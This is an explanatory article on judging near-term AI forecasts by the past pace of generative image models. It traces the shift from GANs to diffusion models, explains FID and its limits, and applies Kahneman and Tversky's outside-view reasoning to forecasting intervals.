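# Judging near-term AI forecasts by the past pace of generative models

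## What it means to judge a forecast by past pace

A near-term forecast about AI is a checkable claim about what AI systems will do by a stated date within about five years. People often judge such a forecast by the speed of some earlier change. A standard example is image generation, where diffusion models displaced generative adversarial networks (GANs) as the leading method around 2021 and 2022. Both are generative models, which are trained to produce new images, text, sound or video that resemble their training data.

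Suppose someone in 2019 had to predict, from the best GAN pictures of the time, what a computer would draw from a sentence in 2022. Those pictures were portraits of people who did not exist, made with a model called StyleGAN, and many would have passed for photographs. But StyleGAN turned random numbers into faces and could not take a sentence as input. A few other GANs accepted written descriptions, though Mikhailiuk's Cambridge lecture *Generative AI for Image Synthesis* lists conditioning (steering the output with labels or words) among the weak points of GANs in general.

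GANs were five years old in 2019, the year of the question. Even a sensible three-year forecast based on their past pace would have been much too slow, because the next big advance came from a different model family (a group of models built on one basic training method). Such a forecast might have included larger faces, cleaner hair, then cars and bedrooms, with a little control by text. Mikhailiuk's timeline has diffusion models starting in 2019, so the successor to GANs was already in the literature, though only barely.

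### The inference and where it breaks

Today people draw a lesson from that miss and apply it to new forecasts. Written out, the argument has three steps.

1. A past change took a certain time. Image generation went from GAN portraits to pictures of almost anything a sentence describes in about three years.
2. The change in the new forecast is like the past one.
3. So the new forecast allows too much time, too little, or about the right amount.

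The dating can fail because somebody has to choose the endpoints. The change took three years if measured from the StyleGAN portraits of 2019, but eight if measured from the first GANs in 2014. A forecast that allows five years for a similar change in video looks too slow against the first figure and too fast against the second, though only the start date differs. The end date is just as open to choice, since a first paper, a public product and a reliable system can be years apart.

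The comparison can fail because the past change had a cause that the new case may lack. In image generation, the cause was a new training method. If no comparable method is coming in the forecast's field, the past pace is a poor guide. The choice of example also introduces selection bias, because people remember image generation for how fast it moved, and nobody builds an argument on the tasks where generative models made no progress for a decade.

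The conclusion can be wrong even when the past change is dated correctly and resembles the forecast one. A single case doesn't show how much the durations of such changes vary. If similar changes have taken anywhere from two to twelve years, one that took three is weak evidence against a forecast of five. The forecaster also has to count from the current level of performance, which is easy to get wrong when the system that comes to mind is a year or two old.

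### How the models make pictures

Judging whether a new case resembles the old one takes some idea of what changed inside the systems.

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image in a single pass. The discriminator receives either a real photograph or the generator's output and returns a probability that the image is real. Training alternates between adjusting the discriminator to make fewer mistakes and adjusting the generator so that the discriminator makes more. The generator never receives a real photograph and learns only from how its output would have to change to raise the discriminator's probability. After training, the generator alone makes the pictures. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) explain in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* that this training is fragile because it is a game between two players, and the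 usual method of small downhill steps may never settle. A GAN can also suffer mode collapse, where the generator repeats a few prototypes and loses the variety of the real data.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes in random noise ε, a little or a lot:

x = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · ε

Here a is a number that falls from nearly 1 (almost clean) to nearly 0 (almost pure noise). The network receives the noisy image and the noise level and estimates ε. Since the program added the noise itself, the right answer is always available, and the training signal is the squared error of the estimate. Unlike a GAN, this method doesn't require balancing two competing networks during training. To make a picture, the model starts from pure noise, estimates the noise, removes part of it and repeats, often dozens of times. A sentence can be supplied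 as an extra input at every step. With a common refinement called classifier-free guidance, the model makes one estimate with the sentence and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference. Diffusion models are slower than GANs because they need many passes to make an image, while a GAN needs one. A number of newer systems use flow matching, a related method that learns a more direct path from noise to image and can work with fewer steps.

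An autoregressive image model builds a picture piece by piece in a fixed order, much as a language model builds a sentence. At each step it computes probabilities for the next piece given all the pieces so far, then samples one. The probability of the whole picture is the product of these probabilities, p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …. Early versions worked on raw pixels, which takes 196,608 predictions for a 256 by 256 image with three colour values per pixel. The first version of OpenAI's DALL-E compressed each image into a much shorter string of tokens and modelled text and image tokens as one sequence, with the caption first. Training is stable, but generation is slow, and Mikhailiuk notes that these models have difficulty keeping the whole picture coherent.

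### What FID measures

A claim about pace needs a numerical measure. Research on image generation usually uses the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. It measures how much a set of generated images differs from a set of real ones, so a lower score is better.

To compute it, run the real images through Inception-v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, and record the 2,048 numbers that its last pooling layer produces for each image. Take the average of each number over all the images. Take the covariances too, which describe how much each number varies and which ones rise and fall together. Do the same for 50,000 generated images. Then treat both collections as Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds and calculate

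FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

where m₁ and C₁ are the averages and covariances of the real images, m₂ and C₂ those of the generated ones, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The first term grows as the centres of the two clouds move apart, and the second grows as their shapes differ. With only one feature instead of 2,048, the formula shrinks to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations.

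Heusel and colleagues tested FID by distorting celebrity photographs with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and images from another dataset. FID rose steadily as each kind of distortion increased, while the older Inception Score often fluctuated or stayed flat. To illustrate the scale, they also showed GAN-generated faces with FID scores of 500, 300, 133, 100, 45, 13 and 3.

A one-point drop in FID matters more at low scores because FID is a squared distance. Going from 35 to 34 shortens the underlying distance by about 1.4 percent, while going from 3 to 2 shortens it by about 18 percent.

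Some differences in score are also due to luck. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image model 25 times, changing only the random seeds, and drew ten sets of samples from each copy. The scores ran from 33.59 to 35.69. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples from a finished model. Across four model sizes and a wide range of training lengths, the noise stayed at roughly 1 to 2 percent of the score, and they advise treating any gap below about 2 percent as inconclusive. A one-point gap at a score of 35 is nearly 3 percent, which is above that threshold, but they would still want several training runs before believing it. At a score of 3, a one-point gap is a third of the score, and luck is a poor explanation. These figures come from one type of model on one dataset (ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs), and the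 amount of noise may well differ in other set-ups.

Even a real gap in FID may not mean better pictures. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, increased the number of denoising steps in Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used diffusion model. Individual pictures improved on ImageReward, an automatic quality score, but FID against COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, rose, which counts as worse. Two thirds of the increase came from the generated pictures drifting towards simple compositions with a single subject, while COCO photographs are cluttered. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports a controlled study of six datasets in which how FID responded to better pictures depended on how densely packed the real images were, so a one-point change in FID does not mean the same thing on different datasets.

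FID stops tracking realism at very low scores. Researchers usually compute ImageNet FID against the training images, and a separate set of real ImageNet photographs scores 1.68. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained generators directly on this distance and reached 0.72, which, taken literally, would make the generated images more realistic than real photographs. In a side-by-side comparison, people still preferred the real photographs to images from the best-liked generator.

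FID has a more basic gap for the question put to the 2019 forecaster, because its calculation does not use the sentence that the image is meant to depict. Shuffling the captions among a set of generated images would leave FID unchanged, even though hardly any picture would then match its text. Prompt-following, which is whether an image shows every object, property and relation specified in the text, therefore needs a separate measure.

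### Reference classes, the outside view and causes

A forecaster who has a well-dated change and a decent measure of it must still decide how much that one change should count. The standard answer goes back to *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), which divides a forecaster's information into singular and distributional. For the sales of a new novel, the singular information is the author, style and plot, and the distributional information is how novels generally sell. People rely mostly on singular information, even when it is thin and unreliable, and Kahneman and Tversky thought the neglect of distributional information was perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

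Forecasters using an internal approach work from the parts of the problem, while those using an external approach treat the problem as one of many and look at how long such projects usually last. These approaches are now known as the inside view and the outside view. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argue that the inside view leads to overly optimistic forecasts because it anchors predictions on plans and scenarios.

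The outside view needs a reference class, the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Kahneman and Tversky require that the new case belong to the class in a meaningful way, and that the outcomes of past cases be known or reasonably easy to estimate. These requirements conflict. In forecasting a new novel's sales, all hardcover novels make a large class with good statistics, but a very mixed one. Books by the same author are the most natural comparison, but there may be only a few, and the new one could easily sell more or fewer copies than any of them. Kahneman and Tversky suggest books on the same topic as a compromise.

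A forecaster with a claim about AI video faces the same choice of reference class. The class of all cases where one technology replaced another is large, but it includes cases like steamers replacing sailing ships, which have little to do with neural networks. The switch from GANs to diffusion is only one case. The forecaster should probably use a class between these two, made up of changes of leading method across image, speech, text and video models, though it is small and somebody has to compile it.

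With a class in hand, Kahneman and Tversky offer a correction. Start from the average of the class and move towards the intuitive estimate only as far as the forecaster's record justifies:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

where r is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes. In their example an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies and books of its type average 4,000. The editor thinks that, given two manuscripts, he would pick the better seller 80 percent of the time. Doubling that share and subtracting one gives a rough r of 0.6, and the corrected estimate is 8,800 copies. With invented numbers for AI: if similar changes averaged six years and a forecaster with the same r feels sure of two, the formula gives 3.6.

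The range around the estimate should also stay wide. Under standard statistical assumptions, its width is the width of the class's range times √(1 − r²), so a forecaster whose r is 0.4 should give a range only 8 percent narrower than someone who knows nothing about the case.

A forecaster who reasons from causes instead lists what has to happen (a method that works, enough data and computing power, a company willing to pay for it) and estimates each part. Kahneman and Tversky object that plans can go wrong in many ways. A builder who faces ten independent hazards, each with a 5 percent chance of causing a delay, has about a 40 percent chance of at least one delay, and people's intuitive estimates are rarely close to that. In construction, this error mostly makes forecasts too early, but in technology, reasoning from causes can also make them too late. Somebody in 2019 who listed the obstacles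 to controlling GANs with text, and estimated when researchers would overcome each one, would have left out every route that avoided GANs.

The case for the outside view has limits. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some problems are essentially unique, and their examples were forecasts about technology and science, namely the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukaemia. They also said that nobody had systematically tested their procedures. Kahneman often told the story of a textbook project on which a colleague compared the team with similar ones and reached a grim forecast that proved very accurate. In McKinsey Quarterly, he called that accuracy a fluke and claimed only that the outside view, with a properly chosen reference class, indicates roughly what outcome to expect.

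The past pace of generative models can supply a starting range for a forecast. The forecaster then has to consider causes to decide whether the new case belongs in the reference class and how far to move from the class average.

### The order of work

The forecaster first dates the past change, writing down both endpoints before anyone looks at the forecast, because the choice of endpoints alone can determine the answer. The next step is to identify what caused the change, since a pace that depended on a new method carries over only if something similar is driving the new case. The forecaster then chooses a measure that bears on the claim. A forecast about obeying a paragraph of text needs a measure of prompt-following, and a fall in FID would be almost no evidence for it. The forecaster then establishes how well the best systems do today on the chosen measure, and checks how earlier forecasts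 of the same kind turned out and whether they missed in a consistent direction. Kahneman and Tversky's advice on awkward reference classes helps with this check. They note that development projects in different technologies may have little in common in their absolute costs, but their percentage overruns are comparable. Forecasts about very different AI tasks can likewise be compared by the size of their misses. Finally, the forecaster gives a single probability, with a date and resolution criteria, which are the written rules for deciding whether the forecast came true.

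## How long the change from GANs to diffusion models took

Diffusion models first beat GANs on ImageNet, a hard and widely used test, in May 2021. That was a little over six years after the first diffusion paper and eleven months after the first diffusion model that made good pictures. The two intervals suit different kinds of forecast.

The dates below are when each paper first appeared as a preprint. Conference dates are later, and using them can change an interval by months. For example, *Ten Years of Image Synthesis* (2022), an online timeline, lists the first GAN paper under December 2014, although the preprint came out in June.

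### GANs take the lead

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, trained the first GANs on handwritten digits, small faces and CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs 32 pixels wide. FID did not exist until 2017, so they used an older test. It places a bell-shaped bump over every generated image, adds the bumps into a probability distribution, and takes the logarithm of the probability that this distribution gives to unseen real images. Higher scores are better, and the GAN scored 225 on digits, against 214 for the next-best model. On faces it scored 2,057, below the 2,110 of an autoencoder (a network that compresses images and rebuilds them). Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that their samples were at least competitive with those of the better existing models.

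The first diffusion model followed nine months later, in March 2015. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015) ran the same test on the digits in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*. Diffusion scored 317 bits and the GAN scored 325 (the earlier 225 converted to bits), while real training images scored 349. The two families were almost level in 2015 on the one test they shared. The near-tie is weak evidence about photographs, because Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that the test is noisy and works badly on data with many dimensions. Nobody could have predicted from those scores which family would lead in 2018 or in 2021.

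*Ten Years of Image Synthesis* describes an explosion of papers on new GAN designs between 2015 and 2020. ImageNet stayed out of reach for a while because a model had to handle all 1,000 of its categories, from fish to cheeseburgers. In *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) used real photographs to show what an ideal generative model would produce on ImageNet, because no model was good enough.

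Twenty months after that tutorial, *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (Brock, Donahue and Simonyan, 2018) presented BigGAN, which generates a picture of a given category. At 128 by 128 pixels, it cut the best FID on ImageNet from 18.65 to 7.4, and it scored 8.1 at 256 by 256. Much of the gain came from scale. Using eight times as many images per training step alone cut the FID from 18.65 to 12.39. Brock and colleagues also found that drawing the generator's random numbers from a narrower range made individual pictures better but the whole set less varied. Training remained unstable, and they had to stop each run before it collapsed.

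*A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* introduced StyleGAN, the model behind the portraits of 2019, in December 2018. By the end of that year, GANs were generating the best photographs of many kinds of object and the best portraits, and diffusion models had produced nothing comparable.

### Diffusion catches up

In June 2020, Ho, Jain and Abbeel wrote in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet shown that diffusion models could make high-quality images. Their own model, DDPM, scored an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10 (lower is better). The best GAN working without labels in their comparison, a version of StyleGAN2, scored 3.26.

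That lead is less than 3 percent, not far above the noise that Dufour and colleagues later measured on a different set-up. The same GAN scored 2.67 when it received category labels. DDPM was clearly behind on bigger pictures, scoring 4.90 on photographs of bedrooms at 256 by 256, where StyleGAN scored 2.35. Ho and colleagues compared their larger pictures to those of ProgressiveGAN, StyleGAN's predecessor. So in June 2020 diffusion models roughly matched GANs on thumbnails but were still a generation behind on larger pictures.

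Eleven months later, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) closed the gap between diffusion models and GANs in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*. They addressed, in turn, two suspected reasons for GANs' lead: researchers had spent years refining GAN designs, and GANs can trade variety for quality, as BigGAN does by drawing its random numbers from a narrower range.

"Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis" tested a series of changes to the denoising network on ImageNet at 128 by 128. The best combination lowered FID by 3 points from 13.21. The improved design alone beat GANs on single-subject collections. It scored 1.90 on bedrooms against StyleGAN's 2.35, 2.57 on horses against StyleGAN2's 3.84, and 5.57 on cats against StyleGAN2's 7.25.

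To trade variety for quality, they used classifier guidance. A classifier is a network that looks at an image and gives a probability for each label. Dhariwal and Nichol trained one on noisy images, so that it could judge a picture that the diffusion model had only half finished. At each denoising step the diffusion model proposes an average μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. The classifier supplies g, the direction in which the pixels would have to change to make the wanted label more probable. The program then shifts the average before drawing the next image:

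shifted average = μ + s · Σ · g

The number s sets how strongly the classifier influences the image. In a first trial, with a diffusion model trained without labels and s = 1, the classifier gave the right label a probability of around 50 percent, but the images meant to show corgis were unconvincing. Raising s to 10 fixed this and lowered the FID from 33.0 to 12.0.

The main result, on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, used a diffusion model that also received the label directly. Dhariwal and Nichol recomputed rival models' scores with their own code where they could, so that differences in software would not distort the comparison.

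- BigGAN-deep, a deeper version of BigGAN and the record holder until then, scored 6.95.
- The diffusion model without guidance scored 10.94, so it lost.
- With guidance at s = 1 it scored 4.59.
- With guidance at s = 10 it scored 9.11, because the pictures became too alike.

The diffusion model's lead in variety was larger than its lead in FID. Recall, the share of real images that lie close to something the model generates, was 0.52 for guided diffusion and 0.28 for BigGAN-deep. Guidance reduced variety somewhat, since recall was 0.63 without it. BigGAN-deep was slightly ahead on precision, the share of generated images that lie close to real ones, with 0.87 against 0.82. Dhariwal and Nichol judged individual images from the two models about equally good, but the diffusion model covered more of the dataset, including close-ups of ostrich heads, flamingos on their own, and a tench without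 an angler holding it.

The obvious objection to diffusion models in 2021 was that they were slow. The FID of 4.59 took 250 passes through the network for each image, while a GAN needed one. With only 25 passes the FID rose to 5.44, which still beat BigGAN-deep. The 25-pass version roughly tied with BigGAN-deep at 128 pixels (5.98 against 6.02) and at 512 pixels (8.41 against 8.43). So by May 2021 diffusion models could match the best-known ImageNet GAN with about 25 passes per image and clearly beat it with 250.

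### A GAN takes the record back

Diffusion models held the lead in FID for nine months. In February 2022, *StyleGAN-XL* (Sauer, Schwarz and Geiger, 2022) reported a GAN that scored 2.30 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. The best diffusion model in the paper's comparison scored 3.94. It was Dhariwal and Nichol's guided model with a second diffusion model to enlarge its pictures. StyleGAN-XL also scored better at 128 pixels (1.81 against 2.97) and at 512 (2.41 against 3.85).

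Few people would have predicted this from StyleGAN2, which had scored 49.20 on the same test. Sauer and colleagues started with StyleGAN3 and added one change at a time, training each version at 128 pixels for 15 days on a single V100 graphics processor. The plain model scored 53.57. The score fell to 22.98 when the discriminator processed images through a ready-made recognition network and the generator worked from a shorter list of random numbers. Better handling of labels, and training on small images before larger ones, lowered it to 19.51. Adding a second recognition network of a different type lowered it to 12.43. Classifier guidance, borrowed from the diffusion work, lowered it to 12.24, and the full training run produced the remaining improvement.

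The result may overstate StyleGAN-XL's image quality, because the model was trained with recognition networks similar to the one used to compute FID. Sauer and colleagues checked this by recomputing the distance with a recognition network whose weights were random. StyleGAN-XL still had the better score, 7.06 against 11.86, where lower is better.

The GAN did not retake the lead in variety. Its recall at 256 pixels was 0.53, nearly double BigGAN-deep's and equal to that of the guided diffusion model with enlargement, but below the 0.63 of diffusion without guidance. Sauer and colleagues placed the variety of their samples between BigGAN's and that of diffusion models.

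Diffusion models later scored under 2.30, but the date doesn't affect any of the intervals discussed below. The reversal is a problem for anyone writing resolution criteria. If a forecaster in mid-2021 had predicted that a diffusion model would hold the best ImageNet FID at the end of February 2022, the forecast would have resolved as false even though the forecaster was right about where the field was going.

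The record also fell fastest when a GAN set it. From BigGAN to the enlarged guided diffusion model, the best score at 256 pixels roughly halved, from 8.1 to 3.94, in 32 months. StyleGAN-XL then lowered it another 42 percent in nine months. Forecasters should be careful about assuming that a family of models stops improving once it loses the lead.

### From labels to sentences

All of these ImageNet models generate images from a label such as "Pembroke Welsh corgi" and do not accept a sentence as input, but the forecaster in 2019 had to consider models that would.

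Generating images from text has a separate history. OpenAI presented the first DALL-E, an autoregressive model, in January 2021, four months before diffusion models beat GANs on ImageNet. *Ten Years of Image Synthesis* puts 2020 to 2022 under transformers, the network design behind large language models, and treats diffusion as one development among several. It also gives much of the credit to CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a picture matches a caption. So at least one observer at the time did not see the move away from GANs mainly as a move to diffusion.

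Diffusion models took over text-to-image work within about eight months. OpenAI released GLIDE as a preprint in December 2021 and DALL-E 2 in April 2022. Google's Imagen followed in May, and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion in August. (*Ten Years* puts GLIDE only a few weeks before DALL-E 2, but the gap was closer to four months.) Researchers were still developing autoregressive models, and Google published one called Parti at about the same time as Imagen.

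The table gives the whole sequence. ImageNet scores are for images of 256 by 256 pixels. The four text-to-image systems have no ImageNet score because their input is a sentence, and developers usually test such systems on captioned photographs. Scores from those tests are not comparable with ImageNet scores.

| Date | System | Family | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2014 | First GAN | GAN | None (FID dates from 2017) |
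| March 2015 | First diffusion model | Diffusion | None |
| September 2018 | BigGAN | GAN | 8.1 on ImageNet |
| December 2018 | StyleGAN | GAN | 2.35 on bedrooms |
| June 2020 | DDPM | Diffusion | 3.17 on CIFAR-10, 4.90 on bedrooms |
| May 2021 | Guided diffusion | Diffusion | 4.59 on ImageNet, 3.94 with enlargement |
| December 2021 | GLIDE | Diffusion | No comparable score |
| February 2022 | StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.30 on ImageNet |
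| April 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Diffusion | No comparable score |
| May 2022 | Imagen | Diffusion | No comparable score |
| August 2022 | Stable Diffusion | Diffusion | No comparable score |

### Which interval to use

Any two dates in the table could mark the start and end of the change. The shortest sensible interval is eleven months and the longest is more than seven years, so the choice of interval matters more than any error in the dates.

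The start date should match the new technology's current state, and the end date should match what the forecast's resolution criteria require. Suppose someone predicts that the public will be able to use a new kind of video model by a certain date. If the method exists only as a first paper with weak results, the comparable period for image models runs from March 2015 to August 2022, or seven years and five months. If it has already matched the leading method on a small test, the period runs from June 2020 to August 2022, or 26 months.

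| Start | End | Length | Forecast it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diffusion paper | First ImageNet win | 6 years 2 months | A new idea will come to lead its field |
| DDPM | First ImageNet win | 11 months | A method that is level on an easy test will win on a hard one |
| First ImageNet win | Stable Diffusion | 15 months | A laboratory result will become something anyone can use |
| First GAN | First ImageNet win | 6 years 11 months | A family will go from invention to losing its lead |

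Diffusion models took six years to go from their first paper to their first win over GANs, but they are a method that succeeded, and most new methods don't. A forecaster can use the six years to estimate roughly how long a successful method might take, but not to predict whether a new one will succeed. In the 2015 test on digits, for example, a method called the generative stochastic network scored 309, close behind diffusion's 317. Six years later, Dhariwal and Nichol's comparison of leading models did not include it.

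Progress over the six years was also very uneven. DDPM came only after five years and three months, and in 2018 there was little to suggest that diffusion was halfway to beating GANs. A timeline that starts in 2019, as Mikhailiuk's does, leaves out this slow period and makes the change seem to have taken about two years.

**From DDPM to first win.** The eleven-month figure makes AI progress look most sudden, but it is easy to misuse because people know only in hindsight that DDPM was the turning point. To avoid this problem, the start can be defined by a rule that a forecaster could have applied at the time, such as the first occasion on which a new family equals the best GAN on any standard dataset. DDPM meets that rule in June 2020. The rule would not have set off many false alarms, at least on CIFAR-10. In Ho and colleagues' published comparison, no family apart from GANs and diffusion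 models had an FID below 25.

Even so, for a forecast about a technology at this stage, eleven months is better treated as an example of how fast such a change can happen than as the expected time.

Stable Diffusion came out 15 months after diffusion models first beat GANs on ImageNet. The ImageNet model couldn't generate images from a written description, so developers had to add that ability as well as package the technology for release. A forecast about a system that already does the whole task in a laboratory might reasonably allow less time.

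Part of the wait also came from a business decision. OpenAI had DALL-E 2 by April 2022, eleven months after the ImageNet win, but restricted who could use it. Stable Diffusion was available to the public almost at once. A forecast that a company would demonstrate such a model would therefore have come true four months before a forecast that anyone could use one. The gap could easily be longer if no competitor is willing to release an open model.

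GANs lost the lead to diffusion models in May 2021, nearly seven years after the first GAN appeared, but that figure overstates how long they were in front. They had no lead in 2014, and in early 2017 no generative model could handle ImageNet properly. For a forecast of how long today's best system will stay the best, the better starting point is September 2018, when BigGAN set its record. That leaves two years and eight months until May 2021. Even that end date is open to dispute, because a GAN held the record again by February 2022.

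People usually quote a figure of about three years, from StyleGAN's portraits to pictures of almost anything, but this is a different interval from those above. By preprint date, it is two years and one month if it ends with the first DALL-E, three years and four months with DALL-E 2, and three years and eight months with Stable Diffusion. Because it starts with one task (generating faces) and ends with another (drawing from text), it is a poor measure of how fast one family of models replaces another. It is more useful for forecasting what people will be able to do by some date, whatever the method.

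### How fast people switched

A forecast can also be about use, such as that most new papers will rely on a certain method or that a tenth of illustrators will work with it. The best measure for the first kind would be the share of image-generation papers using each family of models each year, and for the second, the number of active users. Release dates are a poor substitute for either because they only show when people could start using a method, not how many people used it.

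Paper introductions give a rough idea of opinion in the field. In May 2021 Dhariwal and Nichol still described GANs as the state of the art on most image-generation tasks. By February 2022 Sauer and colleagues, who were building a GAN, wrote that diffusion models had overtaken BigGAN. They argued for continuing with GANs because diffusion models produced images much more slowly and did not work directly with existing GAN tools for editing pictures. Some researchers had good reasons to keep using GANs, so a count of papers would probably show GANs declining well after they lost the lead.

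Which models the public used depended on access as well as quality. DALL-E mini, a small open copy of the first DALL-E, appeared in July 2021, and people posted many of its odd pictures on Twitter. *Ten Years of Image Synthesis* says that interest in it revived in the spring of 2022 because DALL-E 2 was hard to access. For a time, many people were using an older, weaker autoregressive model while access to the better diffusion model was restricted. That changed in August with Stable Diffusion, which people could run in Google's online notebooks. In October, 17 months after the ImageNet win, the stock-photo company Shutterstock announced that it would offer generated images through a deal with OpenAI.

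Wide public use of a good diffusion model could hardly have begun before August 2022. This precedent suggests that an adoption forecast should allow more than 15 months from when a new method first beats the old one in the laboratory. How much more depends on the share of researchers or users specified in the resolution criteria. The evidence here doesn't show when half of either group had switched, so a forecaster would need a count of papers or users to estimate the extra time.

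## Why image generation changed methods, and what that says about pace

By the end of 2022 most leading image generators were diffusion models, and in a few years computers had gone from drawing faces to drawing almost anything that a sentence described. The dates show that researchers switched methods quickly. The evidence that the switch caused the rapid improvement in pictures is much weaker, though people who cite this history tend to assume it did.

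If data and computing power caused most of the rapid improvement in image generation, AI video, for example, could improve just as fast with its existing methods.

### The usual explanation

Researchers usually say diffusion replaced earlier methods because it trains stably, covers more of the data, and is easy to steer, eventually with text.

The independent writer Gwern's essay *GANs Didn't Fail, They Were Abandoned*, from about the end of 2022, quotes a typical explanation of GANs' instability from the computer scientist Tom Goldstein. Goldstein blamed the contest between a GAN's two networks and said researchers needed three years after the first GAN to find stable ways to train on ImageNet. He thought that training a GAN on the huge, varied collection behind DALL-E would have been extremely challenging. In 2021, Dhariwal and Nichol gave a similar reason for working on diffusion, writing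 that GANs often collapse without carefully chosen settings, while the objective in diffusion training stays fixed.

Better evidence came later. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, built GANs in four sizes using transformers. Their point of comparison was DiT, a transformer-based diffusion model whose developers kept the same training settings at every size. The GANs did not allow this. When Hyun and colleagues trained their second-smallest model with the learning rate that suited the smallest (the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the network's weights), it diverged. With the rates swapped the other way, the smallest model learned very slowly. Their remedy was to lower the rate as the network gets wider:

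learning rate = base rate × (base width / model width)

With this rule, all four sizes trained without further tuning. So GANs are more fragile than diffusion models when scaled up, but this one-line arithmetic rule fixed much of that problem.

Diffusion's advantage in coverage was large in 2021, when guided diffusion had nearly twice BigGAN-deep's recall, but it has since shrunk. The largest GAN that Hyun and colleagues trained had a recall of 0.572 on ImageNet, compared with 0.525 for MeanFlow, a one-step relative of diffusion models. Gwern also doubts that coverage matters much in practice, because most users would rather have good pictures of most things than poor pictures of nearly everything.

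In *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the photorealism of images from published models. Dhariwal and Nichol's diffusion model scored 45 percent without guidance, below the 55 percent for BigGAN-deep, a GAN. Steering the diffusion model with guidance raised its score to 57 percent, only slightly above the GAN's.

Diffusion also owed some of its success to GAN research. When Dhariwal and Nichol tested changes to their network one at a time, the biggest gain, 1.2 points of FID, came from a component they took from BigGAN. They also modeled guidance on a GAN trick.

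### Gwern's argument that researchers abandoned GANs

Gwern thinks that researchers dropped GANs without ever showing that they had failed. His case rests on these points:

- Nobody had shown that GANs scale worse. He knew of one modest scaling study of a diffusion model, some toy-sized ones of autoregressive models on images 32 pixels wide, and none of any GAN.
- The papers that people cited for instability were four to six years old, and some of the experiments used handwritten digits.
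- BigGAN's developers also trained it on JFT-300M, a collection about 300 times the size of ImageNet. Andrew Brock, its lead developer, reported no divergence there, although the model was larger and nobody had retuned it.
- In 2020 Tensorfork, an informal group that included Gwern, trained GANs on a mixture of about 110 million images, and those runs were stable too.
- Gwern asked researchers and readers of Reddit and Twitter for examples of large GAN runs that had failed, and nobody offered one.

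He concludes that GANs disappeared largely by accident. Few people had the skill and the hardware to scale them, and those few changed subject or ran into trivial obstacles. Brock told him he had simply become more interested in other designs. The groups that later trained on billions of images happened to specialise in other methods.

The Tensorfork runs are the weakest part of this argument. StyleGAN2 trained stably on the mixture, but its pictures were mostly suggestive blobs. BigGAN improved steadily, but its pictures were still poor when the group stopped, which Gwern attributes to a software bug and too little training. A stable run that produces bad pictures doesn't show that GANs could have kept up. The lack of reported failures is also only mild evidence, since people rarely publicise expensive runs that fail.

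Gwern infers from the JFT-300M result that scale cures instability in GANs, but the GANs that Hyun and colleagues trained became less stable as they grew. The difference may be that BigGAN got far more data along with its extra size, while the later GANs got bigger on the same ImageNet photographs. If varied data steadies a GAN, both results could be right. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

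### GANs and diffusion models side by side

A fair test would give both families the same data, computing power and effort. Yang and colleagues came closest to this on ImageNet. They evaluated published models from both families the same way and timed them on the same kind of graphics processor, an A100.

| Model | Family | Parameters | FID | Photorealism score | Seconds per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
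| BigGAN-deep | GAN | 85 million | 6.95 | 55% | 27.6 |
| Guided diffusion | Diffusion | 554 million | 4.59 | 57% | 17,671 |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 166 million | 2.30 | 67% | 64.8 |
| DiT | Diffusion | 675 million | 2.27 | 67% | 3,737 |

StyleGAN-XL, a GAN, matches DiT on quality with a quarter of the parameters and is 58 times faster. The two also tie without FID, which Hyun and colleagues think favors StyleGAN-XL. Human raters found no clear difference between them, and on a second measure, which Yang and colleagues built from six other recognition networks, StyleGAN-XL scored 86.52 and DiT scored 86.61.

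The comparison has limits. Although the evaluation was the same, each team had trained its model differently. DiT was also no longer the best diffusion model by then. Another, MDT, scored 69 percent with the raters and had an FID of 1.79. ImageNet pictures mostly show one labelled object, so a tie there is weak evidence of how the models would compare on a street scene with six people.

GigaGAN, a 2023 GAN that generates images from text, is a better test of how GANs handle varied scenes. According to Weights & Biases' short summary, *Outperforming Diffusion Models with GigaGAN*, its developers first tried StyleGAN2 and found that it did not scale to many kinds of object and scene. Their redesigned version was competitive with diffusion models, but *Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* (2024) puts its training at 4,783 A100-days, or about 13 years on a single A100.

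In 2024, R3GAN introduced a more stable training objective. Its discriminator scores each generated image relative to a real one, and the objective penalizes sharp changes in the discriminator's output when an image changes slightly. Hyun and colleagues used an approximate version of this objective in their GAN, which reached an FID of 2.18 in a single pass. That is marginally better than DiT with 250 steps, but the best multi-step diffusion model in their comparison did better, at 1.35.

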